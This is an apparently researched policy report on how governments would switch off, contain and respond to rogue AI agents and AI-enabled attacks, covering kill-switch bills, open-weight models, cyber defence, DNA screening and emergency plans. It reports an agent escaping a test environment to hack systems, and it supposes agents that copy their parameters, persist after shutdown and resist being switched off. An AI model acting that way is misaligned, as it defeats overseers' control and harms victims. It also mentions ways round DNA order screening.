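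Even after a shutdown, technicians have work to do on the victims' computers. The agent may have installed programs that keep running without it, created new accounts or sent stolen passwords elsewhere. If it has copied the model's parameters to a computer that the developer does not control, it can keep running there. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the parameters and activity records, because investigators need them to trace what the agent did, and deleting them would make the clean-up harder.

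Shutting down a model also stops the services that depend on it, which might include a hospital's summaries of patient records or a bank's fraud screening. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern about business continuity. A shutdown in response to $5 million of damage could easily cost more than that, and might put patients at risk.

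The Kill Switch Act therefore lists milder measures for CISA to consider when it writes the rules. A company could slow the model down, disable one capability, or move its customers to a backup or an earlier version. For the agent in the example, disabling its ability to run commands on outside computers might be enough, and the hospital could still use it to summarise records. But engineers need to build and test these partial controls beforehand. In June, Anthropic suspended two models for all users because it had only a blunt control available.

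A company could also delay compliance for financial reasons. One with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so if most of that came from one model, paying the maximum daily fine of $20 million would be cheaper than switching the model off. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order, which would put more pressure on the company than the fine. The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalties would probably do more than either to make executives comply.

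### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A shutdown order works on a hosted model because someone controls the servers it runs on. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download them and run the model elsewhere. An order can require the developer to delete its own copies and take down the download page, but it cannot remove the copies on other people's computers.

The files are easy to store. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces that to 200 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Running the compressed model quickly requires at least three data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which a criminal gang could rent or buy.

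The FRONTIER Act's July text would extend an order to modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not clearly bind someone in another country who had downloaded the model before the order. The Kill Switch Act could apply to a large company that sells access to an open-weight model, but not to hobbyists or academics who run it for non-commercial purposes.

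Governments can still slow the spread of a released model by asking download sites to remove copies and cloud companies to refuse to run it. This would inconvenience casual users and might stop attacks that need thousands of chips. It would do little about copies on private machines, and foreign governments may not cooperate. American officials have been considering whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. They could keep American companies from using such a model, but they couldn't order Moonshot to recall files it no longer controls.

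Once an open-weight model is published, a country depends on its defences, so the last good chance to prevent harm is before publication, when a developer or regulator can still test the model and decide to keep it private.

### Objections to shutdown powers

Critics' most practical complaint is that the triggers are vague. Bureau of AI points out that the recent California and federal proposals assume someone will recognise an imminent catastrophe. The Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control is too broad. Read literally, it covers an AI assistant that, against its developer's wishes, flatters users to keep them talking, because the assistant is pursuing an unintended goal. The bill's defenders can reply that any order must be "proportionate", which would rule out a national shutdown over flattery. But the Secretary, and later a court, would decide what is proportionate.

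A numerical trigger is clearer but may apply too late. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that the emergency power applies only to harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, far more than any known incident has caused. Officials would have to predict such harm from early signs, and their estimates could differ widely. It may be best to let officials impose mild restrictions after a small incident but require stronger evidence for a full shutdown. The July bills contain parts of this approach, but neither sets different standards of evidence for different measures.

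Computing thresholds can also miss dangerous models that need little computing power to train. If a suitable chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, close to the FRONTIER Act's 10^26. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's training suggests that some capable models need less than either. CISA could update its definition every year, but under the July FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise the computing threshold, not lower it to cover a small, efficient and dangerous model.

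The risk of political abuse is harder to dismiss. A president could use a shutdown order to punish a company that criticised the government or to help a rival. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would first appeal to the same Secretary who issued the order. The Secretary would have five days to respond, and no response would count as a refusal. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company with no constitutional claim might wait 45 days before a court could consider its case, and could permanently lose customers in that time.

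Supporters can reply that the government already stops models, with fewer safeguards. The June controls are one example, and a Politico article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes White House "clampdowns" on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Secretary to notify Congress within three days of an order, publish final orders and justify the decision at a hearing. It would also bar officials from using any other power to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. These protections are better than the current ad hoc approach, though a faster route to court would strengthen them.

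Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. If Congress replaces today's improvised routes with an exclusive new power and sets the threshold for using it too high, officials may have no lawful way to act on a serious but smaller danger. That criticism applies in part to the July FRONTIER Act, although the Act would let the Secretary act before going to a judge.

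Supporters of open models worry that a duty to maintain a kill switch would discourage companies from publishing their models' parameters. The Kill Switch Act reduces this risk by covering only companies that provide a hosted or similar service and earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. But it would still be unclear what a large company that both hosts and publishes a model must be able to switch off. Legislators could limit the duty to copies that the company or its contractors control. Open models run by others would then be exempt, whether they are useful, like those that Hugging Face used to investigate the July hack, or dangerous.

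Finally, few outsiders know whether companies could carry out an order quickly. Bureau of AI argues that a shutdown power is of little use if nobody has tested the procedure. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to have the technical means and would let officials check that they had obeyed an order, but it does not explicitly require drills. The June suspension showed that Anthropic could cut off its customers, but it did not test whether engineers could find and stop an agent using stolen accounts, or whether hospitals could cope without the model. CISA could require both tests in its rules, starting with less important services so that a failed drill would not cause an emergency.

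## How do countries defend against AI-enabled attacks?

Countries defend against AI-enabled attacks mainly by doing ordinary security work faster. Britain uses frontier models to find flaws in government software, the United States has set up a clearing house to sort flaws by urgency, and the European Union, China and Singapore require companies to report attacks or flaws within hours or days. Fixing the flaws is usually the bottleneck. An important technical defence against biological weapons is screening people who order synthetic DNA, but many buyers and sellers are not legally required to take part, and determined people can get around it.

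### The defender's task

A defender has to fix weaknesses before attackers use them, notice intruders who get in anyway, and stop them from reaching other systems. In a hospital, fixing weaknesses means keeping a list of every device and program, learning when one has a flaw, getting a fix from the supplier, checking that the fix doesn't break anything, and installing it when nobody needs the equipment. Technicians can't update some medical equipment without the manufacturer's approval, so they have to isolate it from the rest of the network instead.

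Staff detect intruders by looking for unusual behaviour, such as a nurse's account logging in to 200 computers at three in the morning. They limit the spread of an attack by giving each account as little access as possible, so that the nurse's stolen password opens the ward's records but not the backups.

AI agents leave defenders less time to respond. An agent can try thousands of possible ways into a system. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that an update fixed. This used to take a specialist days, but a capable model can do much of it quickly, so users have less time to install the update before attackers can exploit the flaw.

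Detection has been uneven. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's models within days in July, but an OpenAI agent's activity in Australia's Medicare portal took months to come to light, according to Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). Baker wants organisations to monitor what agents do while they are running. Her company sells security products, so she has an interest in recommending this, but her point is sound, because a rule that victims must report an attack within a day of discovering it achieves little if discovery takes months.

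### Why finding flaws faster is not enough

Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

Large companies can keep up to some extent. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), but its customers still have to install the fixes. The volunteers who maintain much of the free software that hospitals and banks depend on have fared worse. In a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity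 Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is a repair rate of about 4%, although some of the reports were probably recent and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without the ledger showing it.

If the team can keep pace with new reports, a simple formula gives the number of known flaws waiting for repair at any time:

open flaws ≈ flaws found per day × average days to fix one

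An organisation that finds 10 flaws a day and takes 50 days to fix each one has a backlog of about 500. If AI triples the rate of discovery and the repair time stays the same, the backlog grows to 1,500. If AI instead cuts the repair time to eight days, the backlog falls to 80, and discovery could then rise about sixfold before the backlog returned to 500.

The formula gives too favorable a result for a team that fixes flaws more slowly than a model finds them. If technicians can fix 12 flaws a day and a model finds 30, the backlog grows by 18 a day and passes 6,500 within a year. The unfixed flaws were already in the software, but attackers with a similar model can find them too, and a long list of them is worth stealing.

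Deciding which flaws to fix first helps because, as VulnCheck found, attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. A hospital that knew which flaws those were could leave most of the others until its next routine update. But attackers choose which flaws to exploit, and cheaper tools may let them use ones that were once too much trouble.

### Britain's programme

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 12 October 2026 about two pilots in which officials used frontier models to look for weaknesses in government systems. The officials found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories (collections of a program's source code) across 18 departments, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. The government is now extending the programme, starting with the systems at highest risk.

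That is about two and a half flaws per repository. The total is hard to judge without knowing how many were serious or how many a conventional scanner would have caught. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) calls them "potential" vulnerabilities, so some may never have been usable in an attack. Still, officials repaired the flaws they found.

In a speech the same day, Narayan gave a more impressive figure. He said that the time taken to fix identified weaknesses had fallen from 50 days to eight, Muncaster reports. He partly credited the government's central monitoring service, which watches for weaknesses across the public sector. If he is right, the administrative work of telling the right person about a flaw and following up until they fix it may have improved British security as much as any frontier model.

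Narayan also announced work on how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and confirmed that the AI Security Institute was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The minister told Parliament that Britain had worked with the developers and the US government to "retain" access. However, Muncaster reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models, and that the institute had only just resumed testing. A country that depends on foreign models for its defence can lose its head start if the US government restricts access.

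Security Minister Dan Jarvis did not launch the UK's wider strategy, the National Cyber Action Plan, until 9 December, less than two weeks after the Department for Work and Pensions confirmed an attack on its systems. The plan covers businesses as well as the state and has more than 40 measures, including a ransom payment ban, mandatory reporting and a legal defence for security researchers. Most of its effect depends on a further bill that the government has not yet published, according to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026). Michael Brunton-Spall, a senior official in the Government Cyber Unit, told a House of Lords committee that the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience", according to Martin's *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026).

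### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain's main cyber law for essential services dates from 2018 and covers energy, transport, health, drinking water and some digital services. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as ministers introduced it, would extend the law to data centres, companies that run other organisations' IT, and companies that control the power use of many devices at once, such as car chargers. It would also let regulators designate critical suppliers.

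The power over suppliers addresses a weakness, because an attack on a supplier can disrupt the services that rely on it. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that tests blood for London hospitals, with no known use of AI. The hospitals' own computers kept working, but doctors had to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments.

Under the bill, organisations would have to notify their regulator within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Some would also have to tell their customers. If a threat to a regulated company's systems endangered national security, ministers could direct the company to act, for example by isolating a machine or monitoring a network more closely. The original text set the maximum penalty for ignoring such a direction at £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Later amendments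 would let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers, as Townsend (2026) reports in *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*.

None of this was written with rogue agents in mind. In October, Narayan said that the government was considering how the bill could cover loss of control and near misses, and on 19 October the government tabled an amendment. The amendment would help officials find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Most of the detail would come later, in regulations on which the government will consult industry. Companies therefore don't yet know what would count as an AI near miss, and a definition that included every odd action by an agent would produce more reports than the regulator could handle.

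Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. British inspectors can't simply enter offices abroad, so in practice the power would depend on how much a company valued its British business. If Smith is right about the scope, the clause could also give Britain a legal way to test models without the developer's consent, which it now needs.

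By contrast, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee called the bill's scope "limited" in a report on 16 November and urged ministers to regulate more organisations. The bill excludes most of the public sector, including central government departments, which follow a separate action plan from January 2026. Peers had already defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of the law and a register of hostile foreign powers. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Ministers cannot use any of these powers until the bill passes.

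### The American order and Gold Eagle

Much of Executive Order 14409 is about cyber defence. The Congressional Research Service lists the tasks and their deadlines. By 2 July, officials were to:

- make the security of military and intelligence systems a priority;
- issue binding directives on the security of civilian agencies' systems;
- expand AI-enabled defensive tools, and extend cyber services to states, local authorities and critical infrastructure;
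- identify grants for research on finding flaws with AI;
- form a clearing house for flaws and threats.

The government also had until 1 August to expand its hiring of cyber specialists. The Justice Department must prioritize crimes committed with AI, but it has no deadline for doing so.

The White House launched the clearing house, Gold Eagle, on 14 July. It collects reports of flaws from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs. This is a sensible response to the backlog, because companies that use the same faulty program should not each have to work out how urgent the flaw is. But Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. At the launch, the administration did not specify which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*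 (2026).

The order provides no new money either. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury, which leads on the clearing house, had not specifically asked for funds for it in the 2027 budget. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to fix first. There is little public evidence of results. It would be useful to know how many flaws have been repaired and how long each took on average, figures that Britain has given for its own systems.

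The role of CISA, the civilian cyber security agency, is also uncertain. The agency has the closest links with hospitals, water companies and local governments, but it lost about a third of its staff in 2025. It is part of Gold Eagle, but had no visible role in the White House's next AI security project, as Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. A rural water company with one IT technician is unlikely to have contacts at the White House, so the order's promise to extend cyber services may do little for it if CISA can't reach it.

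### The European Union, China and Singapore

Other countries rely more on legal duties to report attacks and flaws. The rules below apply whether or not AI was involved.

| Rules | Who must report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's bill (not yet law) | Essential services, data centres, IT service companies | 24 hours |
| EU's NIS2 Directive | Medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, and central government | 24 hours |
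| EU's Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products, when attackers are exploiting a flaw | 24 hours |
| China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities | Makers of network products, for flaws they learn of | Two days |
| China's 2025 rules on incidents | Operators of critical infrastructure, for serious attacks | One hour |
| Singapore's Cybersecurity Act | Owners of critical computer systems | Two hours |

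The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does the most to speed up the repair of security flaws, because it makes the companies that can fix them responsible for doing so. From December 2027, makers of digital products will have to supply security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act set September 2026 as the start date for its reporting requirements. The older NIS2 Directive depends on national laws, and in May 2025 the European Commission was still pressing 19 member states to finish theirs, seven months after the deadline.

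China requires companies to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days, often before a fix exists. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares these reports with bodies linked to China's intelligence service. A report that helps a Chinese hospital protect itself can therefore also help a Chinese spy break into a foreign hospital. The US National Security Agency has a similar conflict of interest, because it helped set up the clearing house but also collects foreign intelligence, sometimes by using flaws it has not disclosed.

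Singapore supervises fewer organisations and places more requirements on each. Owners of critical systems must assess their risks every year, commission an audit at least every two years and take part in national exercises.

A report made within an hour or two can't contain much, and writing it takes staff away from responding to the attack. Its benefit is that it can warn other potential victims. The July hack took a weekend, so a warning within 24 hours could have reached other companies while the hack was still going on. If an AI agent attacked forty hospitals in one night, even a two-hour deadline might be too slow.

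### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies. A customer uploads a genetic sequence, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Medical researchers routinely order DNA this way, but someone trying to recreate a dangerous virus might also need it. Even an AI model that gave perfect instructions could not supply the DNA, so screening orders works as a defence whichever model the person used, including an open-weight model with no safeguards.

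The company's software compares each stretch of the order with a database of pathogens and toxins. If a stretch matches a dangerous organism more closely than any harmless one, a biologist reviews it. Staff also check that the customer is a real laboratory with a plausible reason for the order. They can ask questions, refuse the order or call the police.

Many of the largest gene synthesis companies voluntarily screen orders for synthetic DNA through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In 2024 the US government adopted a policy under which federally funded laboratories would have to buy from companies that screen, but it didn't cover privately funded buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission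 proposed a legal duty to screen in December 2025, as part of its Biotech Act.

Two experiments show how much can get past screening. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. Single fragments can't infect anyone, and assembling a working virus takes skill, but the companies were supposed to notice. In the second experiment, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that the new versions kept the predicted shape of the originals but had unfamiliar sequences, and that some screening programs missed many of them. After the developers updated their software, it caught on average 97% of the versions most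 likely to work. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

The second result is fairly encouraging because the defenders found the gap first and closed most of it. Other gaps need laws more than software. A buyer can split an order among several companies so that none sees all of it, or use a company that doesn't screen orders. Some laboratories now make DNA on their own benchtop machines, so nobody else sees the order unless the manufacturer has built in screening. A country that made screening compulsory would still depend on others to do the same, because DNA can be mailed across borders.

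### The move to post-quantum cryptography

In December 2026, governments had to respond to an AI discovery that could weaken defences everywhere at once. Banks, hospitals and governments protect data with cryptography based on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. Experts have long expected quantum computers to solve some of these problems eventually, so in 2024 the US standards institute published replacement methods, known as post-quantum cryptography, and governments planned a gradual switch. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to switch their most important systems by 2031 and the rest by 2035.

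On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies told the US government before the public. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to finish their own switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

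Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move. After a briefing from the Americans, the NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

This was a good test of early warning, and the system mostly worked. The discoverers held back the details, and officials in two countries gave consistent advice. But because of the secrecy, hospitals don't know which algorithms are weak, so they can't tell which of their systems to replace first. They can still list where they use cryptography, which is slow work and has to come first anyway. Hospitals can't simply copy the AI companies' timetable, because a website may need only one software update, while an insulin pump may have to be replaced.

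The replacements also carry some risk. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack, found by an internal Claude model, on certain problems in lattice mathematics, the basis of the main post-quantum standards. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break those standards. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. Governments should therefore buy systems that let technicians change the cryptography again.

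### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

AI models that can find software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Defenders often confirm that a flaw is real by writing a small program that exploits it, and attackers need much the same program. Developers can train a model to help only approved security teams with this work, but people can lie about who they are, and open-weight models will soon do some of it for any user.

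In principle, defenders have some advantages. They can read their own source code, which attackers often can't, and a single repair can protect every customer who installs it. They can also get a new model first. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government may receive a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. An agency that fixes flaws in eight days could finish repairs within that month, but one that takes 50 days would still be working on them when the model reached other people.

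Attackers need only one way in, and they don't have to test whether their work breaks the scanner. They can also pick the slowest victim, while a government has to protect every potential victim.

Evidence from 2026 so far suggests that attackers have the advantage, at least in the short run. The number of recorded flaws has more than doubled while the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, though such reports rarely prove which tools an intruder used.

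The NCSC is more hopeful. It found the autumn's attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. If that remains true, the organisations at risk are mostly those that don't do routine security work. A large bank can probably keep up by using its money and its own AI models, but a small hospital with old scanners and two technicians cannot, and a national average would hide this difference.

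## What would happen in an AI emergency?

Officials in most countries would treat an AI emergency as a cyberattack, an epidemic or whatever else it most resembled, and follow the plan for that. China has guidelines for security incidents at generative AI services, and Britain is setting up a specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents. The hardest case for existing plans is an AI system that has escaped control but hasn't yet hurt anyone. It would rank low on the usual severity scales, and often no department would clearly be in charge.

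The table shows who would probably take each step if AI agents attacked hospitals, the sort of AI emergency that existing plans cover best. Many entries follow from general emergency or cyber security rules that don't mention AI.

| Step | China | United States | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developer or victim; local officials | Developer or victim | Developer or victim; NCSC | Developer or victim; Australian Signals Directorate |
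| Report | To local government, which passes it up | To the FBI or CISA; developers also report to some states | To a regulator or the NCSC | To the Australian Signals Directorate |
| Severity rating | Cyberspace Administration | Federal cyber agencies | NCSC | Australian Signals Directorate |
| Decision | Province; Party leaders and central government for the worst events | White House and a coordination group of agencies | Lead department; senior ministers for the worst events | Cyber security minister |
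| Containment | Developer and victim, under official direction | Developer and victim, with help from CISA and the FBI | Developer and victim, with help from the NCSC | Developer and victim, with help from the Signals Directorate |
| Continuity | Hospitals and local government | Hospitals, states and cities | Hospitals and local emergency planners | Hospitals and states |
| Recovery | Local government; central government investigates the worst events | Hospitals and states, with federal help | Hospitals and the lead department | Hospitals and states, with federal help |

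If a model instead copied itself onto rented servers and resisted attempts to switch it off, without breaking into anything, most of the entries would be doubtful. There would be no hacked organisation to report the incident, and perhaps no cyberattack for the cyber agencies to rate.

### Noticing and reporting an incident

Victims would often be the first to notice an incident, as Hugging Face was in July, but they may not know whose model is responsible. A developer's records may show which account an agent is using, but someone has to give the developer a reason to check them.

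China's guidelines, which the standards committee TC260 issued in September 2025, recommend that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies renting out computing power also watch for AI systems copying themselves. That might catch a system running on rented chips, but not one running on other machines, such as a hospital's office computers.

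Nobody has settled which warning signs matter most. A study for the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks.

In China, the CPC Central Committee and State Council's National Emergency Response Plan (*国家突发事件总体应急预案*, February 2025) requires anyone who learns of an emergency to report it, for example by calling the police. It also forbids local officials to delay, falsify or conceal reports. American states and the EU have reporting rules specifically for AI companies.

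| Rules | Trigger | First deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
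| EU code of practice, for the most capable models | Serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cyber security breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems (delayed until December 2027 or later) | Serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 for most others | National market surveillance authority |
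| British work on near misses | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

These deadlines are long for software that can copy itself. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent starts on 10 computers and the number doubles every six hours. It would be on 160 computers after one day, about 2,600 after two and 41,000 after three. A developer could meet New York's deadline and still report too late for officials to warn most of the victims. California's 24-hour deadline is more useful, but it applies only if the developer recognises that lives are at risk.

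The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. OpenAI might not have had to report the July hack under California's definition of a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt and the hack began in a test. Europe's category for serious cyber security breaches fits the hack better. The American rule on models that deceive their developers comes closest to a duty to report near misses, but it excludes tests, where much of the alarming behaviour of 2026 happened.

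The near-miss rules that Britain is considering could close that gap. Companies will be more candid if a report can't easily be used against them, and the European code helps by making clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Getting a warning to someone who can act

Officials can't act properly on a report they don't understand. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in the US government two years before the July hack, and described three scenarios in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. In the first, a company loses control of a system that is speeding up its own AI research. In the second, a foreign state steals the parameters of a powerful model. In the third, a developer publishes a model's parameters, and users soon bypass the safeguards that stop it from helping with biological weapons.

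Each scenario describes the model, the developer and how much officials knew about the danger. This is followed by an analysis of how the government could detect the threat, how it could respond and where it would probably fail.

They found gaps at every stage. Under President Biden's executive order, developers had to share the results of safety tests, but an engineer who noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal test had no duty to tell anyone. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to call. A senior official might not see why a model that was good at AI research was a security matter. If a thief had already copied the model's parameters, the government would have few options.

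Their ten recommendations included regular interviews with AI company employees, a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, government inspectors inside the companies, a preparedness office, drills and written plans.

The method is good at finding missing links but can't show which matter most. The researchers invented the scenarios based on assumptions they considered plausible, and did not estimate how likely any of them was. Still, one detail of the first scenario proved realistic. The company's safety team fears that the model will soon be able to hack its way out of a secure research environment, and OpenAI's models did roughly that in July 2026, though not in order to take over.

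President Trump has since revoked the reporting rules that the researchers wanted to strengthen, but California's whistleblower protections and the SAFE AI Act's plan for embedded evaluators are close to what the researchers recommended.

### How serious is it?

An incident's severity rating determines which officials are alerted. The US government rates cyber incidents on a six-level scale, described in Matthews's *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. Level zero, white, is for an unconfirmed or insignificant incident. Level three, orange, is for one expected to have a measurable effect on public safety, national security or the economy. Level five, black, is for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. The British and Australian cyber agencies also sort incidents into six categories.

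China rates most emergencies on four levels, from "ordinary" to "especially major". TC260's guidelines for generative AI services also use four levels, and divide incidents into ten types, including data leaks, cyberattacks and harmful content. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the rating depends on how important the affected services and data are, how much business is lost and how much harm results.

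Scales like these work reasonably well for a ransom attack, where the damage is visible early, but less well for loss of control. An agent that had spread to thousands of computers and done nothing else would have caused little measurable harm, so a cautious official might rate it yellow or green on the American scale. By the time it had caused enough harm to be rated black, it might be much harder to stop.

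A better scale would also measure how hard it is to regain control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five levels, and at the highest, the harm is large-scale and corrective measures no longer work. But somebody must still decide which level justifies emergency action, and Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for doing so.

Officials would also need to rate related incidents together. If forty hospitals each lose one computer to the same AI agent, each incident would seem minor on its own. A regulator that sees only its own sector's reports could miss a national emergency, especially if the agent is also inside banks and power companies.

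### Who takes charge?

China's national plan assigns emergencies to agencies by type. The Cyberspace Administration coordinates network, data and information security emergencies, the National Health Commission handles health emergencies, and the Ministry of Public Security handles major threats to public order, including terrorism. The province where a major emergency occurs normally runs the response. This arrangement suits an earthquake better than an AI agent attacking hospitals in twelve provinces, which would require the provinces to act jointly or hand command to the central government. The plan also requires officials to raise the response level decisively for unlikely but very dangerous events, which is a sensible rule for AI.

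The Chinese text of the plan mentions AI safety once, in a long list of things that officials must monitor, along with the weather, food safety and plant diseases. Its list of emergency types includes cyber security incidents but not AI ones. Some foreign commentators overstate how much of the plan concerns AI. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors describe China as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. TC260's guidelines are closer to an AI emergency plan, but they are for companies that provide generative AI and, like China's other AI rules, mainly address harms less severe than catastrophes.

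The guidelines follow the four phases in China's revised Emergency Response Law, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024): prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. China had a small test of its emergency response in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users could simply uninstall, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The authorities acted fast. The national cyber emergency centre warned that the agent could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies.

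The United States has had a National Cyber Incident Response Plan since 2016. CISA published a draft update in December 2024. Matthews still described it as a draft in November 2026, so the government had apparently not adopted it by then. Under the draft, the FBI would investigate and counter the attacker, CISA would help the victims, intelligence officials would analyse the threat, and a Cyber Unified Coordination Group would coordinate their work.

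This arrangement makes sense when the attacker is a criminal gang or a foreign state. But if the agent had escaped from an American company's test, the FBI would be investigating the company whose engineers CISA most needed to talk to, and the company's lawyers might advise it to share as little as possible.

RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants acted as the senior committee of the National Security Council and recommended a response to an AI crisis. Such exercises can reveal which decisions nobody has prepared for, though four runs can't predict what a real president's advisers would do.

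Britain treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, and the government usually manages chronic risks through long-term policy instead of emergency response. It is therefore unclear from public documents who would lead the response if an AI agent escaped control. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the science department's own AI risk register included loss of control.

The October announcements were partly an attempt to fix this. Narayan told Parliament that the government would establish a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. According to the Cabinet Office, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute are working on how to respond, because such an incident could develop faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The NCSC brings expertise in networks and the Institute brings expertise in AI models, but neither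 runs hospitals or can decide to close an airport. Ministers will still have to name someone with the authority to make such decisions.

Australia is having the clearest debate about who should be in charge of an AI emergency. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 commits the government to handling AI incidents under the existing Australian Government Crisis Management Framework, which assigns a leader and a plan to each listed hazard. The closest match is cyber incidents, where the cyber security minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates.

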